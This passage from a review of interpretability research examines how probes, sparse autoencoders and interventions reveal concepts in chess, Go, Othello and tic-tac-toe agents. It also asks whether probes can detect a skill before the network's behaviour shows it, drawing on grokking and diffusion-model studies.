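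Finding **v** doesn't require knowing what it stands for. But a single position supplies few constraints, and layer 19 has 16,384 activations, so some vector will almost always satisfy the constraints. To make accidental solutions less likely, the team added inferior lines that branch off later in the sequence, and then filtered the results.

The team first filtered the concepts by whether they could be taught to another network. For each vector, they looked for prototypes, which are other positions where the same vector separates the best line from an inferior one. They took an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final network in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained this "student" to copy the final network's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. This filter eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

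A student taken from training step 16,000 learned much faster from prototypes than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through the prototypes, it reached a level that took AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of self-play. But when tested on random positions, students trained on prototypes also did better than students trained on random positions. The prototypes may be better teaching material in general, so the students' success is weak evidence that the prototypes share one specific idea.

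The second filter tested for novelty. The team extracted the main directions of variation from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games, then measured how accurately each set of directions could reconstruct **v**. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error no matter how many directions they used, which removed another 27.1%. A concept that passes is poorly represented in grandmasters' games, as AlphaZero's network encodes them, but grandmasters might still know the idea and rarely have a chance to use it.

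### Teaching four grandmasters

The four grandmasters who took part all held or had held world championship titles. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. They never saw labels showing which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

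| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before and 24 of 51 (47%) after. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because eight rises, three ties and two falls with this average imply a standard error of at least 0.3 across concepts. With an error that large, the gain is significant by a modest margin at best.

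The gain suggests that studying AlphaZero's solutions helped the players find its moves in new positions, but it doesn't show that they learned the particular concept behind each set of puzzles. They may have learned more generally to consider strange-looking moves. The team acknowledges this possibility but argues that players at this level already look for such moves. A comparison group that studied random AlphaZero puzzles, the same control the team used with the student networks, would have helped to distinguish these explanations. With so few puzzles, the second set may also have been easier by chance.

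Even a large and specific gain would not show that AlphaZero uses the vector, because people can learn something useful from examples grouped by a direction the network does not use. Testing whether AlphaZero uses the vector would require intervening on the network.

The puzzles also show that what the method found is hard to describe. In one, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreats to e3. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later. In another puzzle for the same concept, White prepares to sacrifice a pawn in front of its own king to gain space. The researchers suggest that the concept involves using tactics for long-term aims, but admit that the common element is perhaps not immediately clear. Chess players already know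 each of these ideas, so any novelty lies in how AlphaZero combines them.

### Sparse autoencoders as a search tool

Schut and colleagues' method produces one vector at a time. A sparse autoencoder produces thousands at once. Davis and colleagues had little success when they used these networks to edit a chess model, but researchers more often use them for discovery. An autoencoder approximates a layer's activations **x** as

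**x** ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ(**x**) **d**ᵢ + **b**

where each feature i has a fixed direction **d**ᵢ and a strength fᵢ(**x**), which is zero for most inputs, and **b** is a constant vector. To find out what a feature represents, a researcher looks at the positions where it is strongest.

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, tested how well autoencoders recover concepts that are already known. They trained more than 500 autoencoders for each of two networks, one for chess and one for Othello, that predict the next move from a written list of moves. For each known concept, such as "there is a knight on f3", they found the single feature that detected it best and recorded its F1 score. An autoencoder's coverage is the average of these scores. A second measure, reconstruction, is how well its features together describe the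 whole board, using only features that are at least 95% precise.

| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

High reconstruction with low coverage suggests that the autoencoders often split a concept into fragments. For example, several features may each detect a knight on f3 in certain board positions, without any one of them detecting it in every position. Someone searching for an unknown concept would have to recognise it from these fragments. Some features were more general, including one that detected a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board.

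Even this test depends on a list of concepts. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are sensitive to researchers' preconceptions. Because the measures only cover how many known concepts an autoencoder recovers, they cannot show how many unknown ones it misses.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, applied related methods to all the attention and feed-forward parts of a Leela network. Three chess players rated from 1 to 5 how consistently each feature responded to one kind of situation. Features from the feed-forward parts averaged 4.15 and those from the attention parts 3.73, compared with 2.05 for single neurons. The team also wrote rules for features they thought they understood. One feature seemed to mark squares where the opponent's queen threatened checkmate. The rule held for 67% of the feature's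 activations, but the feature activated in only 10% of the cases that fitted the rule. Lin and colleagues attribute such low figures to the same kind of splitting.

The team also traced a mistake to its possible source. In a position where White could checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen, the network gave that move 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. By changing features and measuring the effects, the team linked the mistake to too much weight on defensive tasks involving the pawn on g2. Hardly anyone would have thought to write a probe label for this. It is a single case, but there is evidence that these unlabelled features affected the move.

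An autoencoder can also recover parts of a strategy. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that sorts shapes into four buckets under one of two hidden rules. The agent learned first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, and was never told which rule applied. It usually tried a move that fit one rule and switched to the other if the game rejected the move. One feature was active mainly at the start of an episode, when the agent put a circle in bucket 1. The game accepted this move about half the time, as expected if the agent was guessing between the two rules.

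The researchers had designed the task to produce such guesses and were looking for them, so that feature is not quite an unexpected discovery. They also trained the autoencoder partly to reproduce the agent's action scores, which favours features related to the agent's choices. For each bucket, they grouped the features that were at least 80% precise. The groups covered every relevant decision but were right only 51.3% of the time, because the features' false alarms added up.

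### Labels from commentators and language models

Another approach still uses a supervised probe but takes its labels from a wider source than the researcher's own list. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, the Go study that found ladders hard to decode, used terms from comments on 10,000 games, such as "atari", a threat to capture stones on the next move. These labels include concepts that no one has defined in code, but only ones that Go players have words for. A concept may also be present in a position even if the commentator doesn't mention it.

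In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) had language models invent the concepts. A model writes a short program that returns true or false for a position. The method keeps the program if its rate of returning true is more than one percentage point higher in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones, and if it doesn't largely duplicate an earlier program. Eight models produced 192 motifs this way. One detects opposing pieces that must stay where they are to block or defend against passed pawns.

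Press and Golubev scored how well motifs generalised to new positions, including near misses in which a weak move had lost the advantage. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 3.1% when simply asked for motifs and 29.6% with this method, the best result of the eight. Press and Golubev say that the motifs describe positions, not the engine's reasoning. But since each motif is a program, researchers could use it to label positions for a probe and see whether a network represents the motif.

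### Do human concepts fade in deeper layers?

If strong networks develop concepts of their own, human concepts might become harder to find in the layers closest to the output. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) report this pattern in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, where they probed an 18-layer transformer. The model plays standard chess at grandmaster level without search but is much weaker at Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-rank pieces and so makes memorised openings useless.

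The standard chess positions came from a collection of 1,500 that experts had labelled by strategic theme. The team also assembled 240 new Chess960 positions, 40 for each of six concepts, and had players rated above 2,200 label them. They used three detectors: a sparse vector similar to Schut and colleagues', logistic regression, and a small neural network that reads a whole layer.

| Concept | Sparse vector, standard chess | Same vector, Chess960 | Neural network, standard chess |
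|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a, b or c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% | 63.4% |
| Advancing the f, g or h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% | 65.3% |
| Centre control | 77.2% | 72.9% | 57.2% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 62.3% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 59.8% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 66.8% |

Lomasov and colleagues report that detector performance falls by 10–20% from standard chess to Chess960, but their own results show falls of 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points across the three detectors. They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. The fall might instead come from the detectors, which the team fitted to standard positions, where a concept tends to occur alongside familiar arrangements of pieces. Fitting them to Chess960 alone did not reliably help, but there were only 240 positions, which is very few for a detector with 1,024 inputs.

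With the sparse vector, accuracy for the clearer concepts fell from around 80–85% in layers 2 to 5 to typically 50–65% by layer 15. The team describes the deeper representations as "alien" and writes that the network becomes less human-like as it becomes more capable. But they compared layers of one trained network, not weaker networks with stronger ones.

*Identifying Concepts Used by Human-Like Neural Network Chess Engines* studies networks trained to play like humans of different strengths. Many concepts were easier to decode from networks that imitated stronger players. Simple concepts peaked in early layers and could decline as complex ones emerged in later layers. *Maia-2* (2024) introduces a single network that can imitate different skill levels. Probing showed that its representation of who stands better varied with the chosen level, while concepts that don't depend on skill stayed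 the same.

These networks have to predict human moves, so human concepts remain useful right up to the output. Training a network to find the best move doesn't create that need. But the decline doesn't occur in every strong game-playing network. In the Go study, probes predicted commentators' terms best from the later layers.

### Alien concepts or poor detectors?

The decline shows that detectors have stopped finding human concepts in the deeper layers. It doesn't show that those layers use concepts unlike ours instead, though they could. The unexplained factors in AlphaZero's later layers and the extra directions in its games are consistent with this possibility.

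The deeper layers could also contain the human concepts in a form that the detectors miss, as happened with the Othello network, where linear probes failed until researchers relabelled the discs as "mine" and "theirs". Lomasov and colleagues' neural network should have been flexible enough to detect concepts that had become nonlinear, but its failure to find them in the deep layers is not evidence that they are absent. It was also the weakest detector on standard chess, where the simple methods succeeded, probably because it had too little data, with at most 1,500 standard positions and about 81,000 activations for each.

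Neither reading has to be true, since the network may have stopped using these concepts by then, as AlphaZero may with its piece count. The evidence so far shows only that the concepts become harder to read linearly in the later layers of one network, so "alien" is too strong a word. A better test would use concepts that a program can label, so that researchers could train a flexible probe on hundreds of thousands of positions from each layer. If the probe recovered the concepts in layer 15, the detectors would have been the problem. If it did not, researchers would still have to find out what the later layers represent instead, for example by changing unlabelled features and observing which moves they affect.

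## Can a probe detect a skill before play shows it?

None of the game studies described so far shows a probe detecting a skill before it appears in play. In other kinds of network, researchers have found abilities that were in place before ordinary behaviour revealed them, but they used interventions or knowledge of the finished network rather than ordinary linear probes. Whether a probe seems to detect a skill first also depends on how researchers define success for the probe and for the behaviour.

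### How the threshold can reverse the order

A concept's lead time is the training step at which the agent first passes the behavioural test minus the step at which the probe first succeeds. Calculating it requires a threshold for the probe and another for the test. The invented figures below follow one concept through five checkpoints, with the probe score normalised so that guessing scores 0%.

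| Training steps | Probe score | Test pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2% | 8% |
| 20,000 | 60% | 20% |
| 30,000 | 75% | 35% |
| 40,000 | 80% | 90% |

Suppose the threshold is a rise of five percentage points. The pass rate crosses it at step 10,000 and the probe score at step 20,000, so behaviour comes first and the lead time is −10,000 steps. If the threshold is instead half of the final value, the probe score reaches its threshold of 40% at step 20,000 and the pass rate reaches its threshold of 45% at step 40,000, so the lead time is +20,000 steps.

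The order flips because the pass rate starts to rise early but climbs slowly, while the probe score starts late and then jumps. The five-point rule suits someone who wants to know where a concept originates, and the half-value rule is better for warning that the agent will soon have mostly mastered a skill. The choice matters for the Hex study, where Lovering and colleagues found that behaviour improved first but both measures levelled off near the end of training, so a lead time based on levelling off would have been close to zero.

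Low thresholds are also easier to cross by luck. A probe that guesses on 500 balanced boards, about as many as the Hex team used for testing, will be at least 55% accurate about once in 70 tries. With some twenty checkpoints and nine concepts, that is frequent enough to produce a few false dates. Repeating the measurements with several random seeds reduces the risk.

A threshold tied to the final probe score, such as half of it, has a different weakness because it depends on when training stops. In the grid-world transformers that Kobayashi and colleagues studied, probes for subgoals became less accurate in networks trained beyond 100,000 steps. A lower final score lowers the threshold, so the concept may be dated earlier even though early training is unchanged.

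### Which behaviour counts as the skill?

A targeted test shows when an agent acquires a skill better than ordinary play does, but it can still miss the skill if the agent needs more time before it moves. Bush and colleagues' fully trained Sokoban agent solved none of 200 blocked-corridor levels when it had to move immediately, but it solved the vast majority when it could stand still for a few steps first.

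Tree search can also make a skill appear in play before the network represents it, as it did in Hex. Lovering and colleagues point out that the opposite order was possible, because training the value output could have taught the network to represent bridges before the search used them.

The most lenient test of whether a checkpoint has a skill would train it a little further on that skill. If the agent shows the skill in play after a few updates, the checkpoint probably already had most of it. The test needs a control, such as giving an earlier checkpoint the same extra training, because some skills are quick to learn.

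The more a test does to draw out a skill, the earlier it dates the skill, and the less room it leaves for a probe to come first. The game studies chose very different kinds of behaviour:

| Study | Behaviour compared with the probes | Which came first? |
|---|---|---|
| Hex (Lovering and colleagues) | Forced tests for each concept, with search | Behaviour |
| AlphaZero in chess (McGrath and colleagues) | Opening moves and matches between checkpoints | Same stretch of training, order untested |
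| Sokoban (Bush and colleagues) | Extra levels solved with thinking time | Rose together |
| Capture the Flag (Jaderberg and colleagues) | How often agents showed each behaviour | Order untested |

### Image generators that could do more than prompts showed

The clearest case of a model having an ability before its ordinary behaviour showed it comes from image generation. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small diffusion models, which create images by removing noise step by step, to draw circles of a specified colour and size. The training images showed large red, large blue and small red circles, and the test was to draw a small blue one, which the models had never seen.

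Early in training, the models responded to this request with something close to one of the familiar combinations. Later, their output turned quite suddenly towards small blue circles. The researchers suspected that the models could already combine the two properties at that turn, before an ordinary prompt produced the right picture. They therefore requested the small blue circle from successive checkpoints in three ways:

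- They gave an ordinary prompt.
- They changed the model's internal representation of the prompt by adding or subtracting the components for particular properties, such as "blue".
- They exaggerated the colour in the prompt, for example by changing its red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7).

With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs reached almost 100% accuracy after about 8,000 steps, and others never did. The other two methods worked in every run from about step 6,000. The ability was therefore present in all five runs by then, about 2,000 steps before ordinary prompts reliably showed it in the successful runs.

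Pushing the model towards blue probably did not supply the missing ability, because the same push did not work before step 6,000 and two different methods began to work at about the same time. Park and colleagues also took the prompt-processing part of the model from the end of a successful run and inserted it into earlier checkpoints. Ordinary prompts then worked from about the same step as with the other two methods. This suggests that the remaining training mostly taught the model to connect the prompt to an ability it already had.

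The gap was wider in a more realistic test with photographs of celebrities. The model did not learn to draw women with hats from ordinary prompts within two million training steps, but interventions began to produce them at around 500,000 steps. Park and colleagues relate this to a distinction in cognitive science between competence (having an ability) and performance (using it in a given situation). For example, a bilingual person speaking one language shows no sign of knowing the other.

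Park and colleagues compare two ways of getting behaviour out of a model, which is not quite the same as detecting a skill early with a probe. They did train classifiers that they call probes, but these graded the finished images, not the activations. A linear probe on the activations might have found "blue" and "small" much earlier, since the model had learned to draw each separately, but that would not have shown that it could combine them.

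The interventions that improved the play of Leela and the Sokoban agent suggest that game-playing networks may have similar gaps. But researchers tried them only on fully trained networks, so the results don't show that the ability developed during training before it showed in play.

There is also reason to expect shorter gaps in agents trained by reinforcement learning. An agent that often meets a situation, and can already do what wins there, gets rewarded for doing it, whereas nothing in the image model's training rewarded it for drawing small blue circles. Long gaps are more likely for positions that rarely come up in training, such as puzzles that require a sacrifice.

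### Progress before a sudden jump

Another positive case comes from arithmetic. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied "grokking", in which a network suddenly begins to generalise long after it has memorised its training examples. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. For 100 and 20, the sum is 120, so the answer is 7.

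The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered all of these correctly but failed on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the training data (epochs), its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

The researchers worked out how the finished network finds the answer. It turns numbers into angles, like positions on a clock with 113 hours, and adds the angles. It then gives each possible answer c a score made up of terms of the form

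cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

where a and b are the two numbers and k is a whole number called the frequency. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. The network uses five frequencies, and adding up their terms makes the correct answer stand out from the others. Removing any one of the five from the output made the network considerably worse, while removing everything else improved it.

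With this knowledge, the team could measure how far the method had developed at earlier checkpoints. For the "restricted loss", they kept only the five frequencies in the output and measured the error. For the "excluded loss", they removed those five frequencies and measured the error on the training pairs. Removing them should barely affect a network that relies on memorised answers but greatly increase the error of one that relies on the angles.

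Until epoch 1,400, the network mainly memorised answers. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, while the error on unseen pairs barely changed. That error then dropped suddenly between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay, which penalises large parameters, removed the memorised answers. The network had therefore been developing the general method for about 8,000 epochs before its error on unseen pairs dropped.

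However, the team could look for those five frequencies only because they had already analysed the finished network. Barez and colleagues note that researchers typically derive progress measures from a completed mechanism, and that grokking is the setting where they have demonstrated these measures most fully. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can't predict when the jump will happen. So the study shows that there was something to detect before the skill appeared, but not that anyone could have recognised it at the time.

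Nanda and colleagues mention AlphaZero's rapid learning of chess concepts as another example of sudden change, but a steep curve alone doesn't show that a skill was developing unseen before the jump. In their experiments, grokking required regularisation, such as weight decay, and the delay before the network generalised disappeared when it had enough training data. AlphaZero's loss also penalises large parameters, but self-play keeps producing new games, so the agent has less opportunity to succeed by memorising. A similar delay could still occur if a crude rule of thumb kept determining the agent's moves while a better method developed alongside it.

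A hidden ability may not build up gradually. Park and colleagues contrast their results with grokking on this point, because in their models even the interventions started to work suddenly. If so, a monitor would have little to measure before the ability appeared.

### How much of a representation does the output need?

A probe may find a concept in activations that have little effect on what the network does. Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, examined how much of a layer's activity is enough to preserve the model's predictions. They studied seven language models at eight checkpoints each, and rewrote the activations of a layer as a sum of components:

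**x** ≈ **b** + Σᵢ mᵢ uᵢ **v**ᵢ

Here **v**ᵢ is the direction of component i, uᵢ is its strength for the given input and **b** is a constant vector. The mask value mᵢ lies between 0, which removes the component, and 1, which keeps it in full. The team looked for the smallest masks that preserved some target, then ran the rest of the model on the masked activations.

The masks kept 73.0% of the available capacity when the target was the activations, but only 6.6% when it was the model's predictions. Accuracy fell by just 0.8 percentage points with the smaller masks, even though they reconstructed the activations hardly better than replacing them all with their average. Much of the variation in a layer therefore seems to have little influence on the next prediction, although a probe can use all of it.

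The comparison between 73.0% and 6.6% is inexact. Bernas and colleagues used the same penalty on mask size for both targets, but the two kinds of error have different scales, so the penalty may have weighed more heavily on one target than on the other. They list this as one possible reason for the difference.

Bernas and colleagues found that training follows no common course. In the three Pythia models, the masks disturbed predictions more at later checkpoints, while in EuroBERT-210M they disturbed them less. Despite its title, the study doesn't date when a concept becomes sufficient. The researchers state that they did not estimate the first checkpoint at which the masks pass a threshold, or follow individual components between checkpoints. The components also have no names, so there is no matching skill to test.

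The method could apply to a game-playing network if it preserved move probabilities instead of next-word predictions. For an agent that uses tree search, the result would describe only the network. A component that barely affects the network's move probabilities might affect its value estimate, and therefore the move the search selects.

### A language model learns tic-tac-toe

Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, probed and tested a game-playing agent at the same checkpoints. They used reinforcement learning to train small language models that already understood text to play tic-tac-toe. The models read a description of the board, wrote out some reasoning and named a move. They received rewards for correct formatting and for legal or optimal moves. The game has only 5,478 reachable positions, so the researchers could compute the best moves for each one.

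The strongest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, went from finding a best move in 8.0% of positions to more than 70%. Probes on its middle layer changed very little:

| Concept | AUC before training | AUC after training |
|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Stage of the game | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Whether a legal game could reach the board | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Strategic situation, such as "must block" or "guaranteed win" | 0.686 | 0.684 |

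The perfect scores for turn and stage are unsurprising, because the prompt either states this information or makes it easy to work out. Both concepts could be decoded before the model had trained on any games, so decoding them did not help predict when it would learn to play well. The result for the strategic situation is more informative. The probe did better than chance from the start but did not improve during training, and neither did a probe with a hidden layer. Monitoring this probe alone would therefore not have revealed the model's progress.

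Nagar and Tan conclude that training made the model rely more on information in the prompt and did not develop higher-level strategic concepts. But the rise from 8.0% to over 70% greatly exaggerates how much strategic skill the model gained, because before training it named a legal move in only 11.7% of positions when asked for one. In positions with at least five options, choosing legal moves at random would find a best move 39.2% of the time. The trained model found one 63.6% of the time in those positions, so its play did improve beyond learning the rules.

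The probes may also have missed strategic computation that happened elsewhere, because they examined activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. Nagar and Tan acknowledge that the model could build up the relevant information while it writes. They also found that the choice of move depends on late layers. For 100 pairs of boards with different best moves, they copied activations at the answer position from one board's run into the other's. Copying at layer 25 of 28 made the model choose the best move for the board the activations came from in 66 cases, compared with 10 without the change. Copying at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect.

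The boards that no legal game could reach show how long a concept can stay decodable without affecting play. Probes separated these boards from legal ones perfectly at every layer tested, yet the model responded with ordinary moves. This does not establish that the model represented the boards as impossible, because many of them have the wrong number of pieces, which a probe can detect without any concept of legality. Training also never rewarded the model for flagging an impossible board, and Nagar and Tan present the result only as an illustration.

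Unlike the other game agents, these models began with a great deal of knowledge from text, possibly including tic-tac-toe strategy. AlphaZero started from random parameters, so its concepts had to develop during training. The flat probe scores are therefore weak evidence of when an agent trained from scratch would acquire a concept.

### How strong is the case for early detection?

Early detection is possible in principle. The arithmetic network developed a general method long before its test results improved, and the image models could combine colour and size before ordinary prompts showed it. But the researchers studying the arithmetic network needed the finished network to know what to measure, and those studying the image models used interventions, not probes, to bring out the ability.

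The evidence from game-playing agents is weak, and it does not suggest that probes detect a skill before play shows it. Of the four studies, only the Hex study compared individual concepts with matching behavioural tests, and the concepts appeared in behaviour first, helped by the search. In the tic-tac-toe study, play improved while the result of the most relevant probe did not change. Neither result rules out earlier detection by a probe for other concepts or in agents without search, and the Sokoban and chess measurements are consistent with a probe detecting a skill slightly before play shows it.

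A probe's warnings must also be right often enough to be useful. Lead times describe only skills that eventually appeared, so even consistently positive lead times wouldn't show how many decodable concepts never lead to a skill. Examples include the impossible tic-tac-toe boards and the concepts that a probe can decode from chess networks that never encountered them in training. On present evidence, a successful probe is a reason to test an agent for the matching skill, but not a reliable forecast that the skill will appear.
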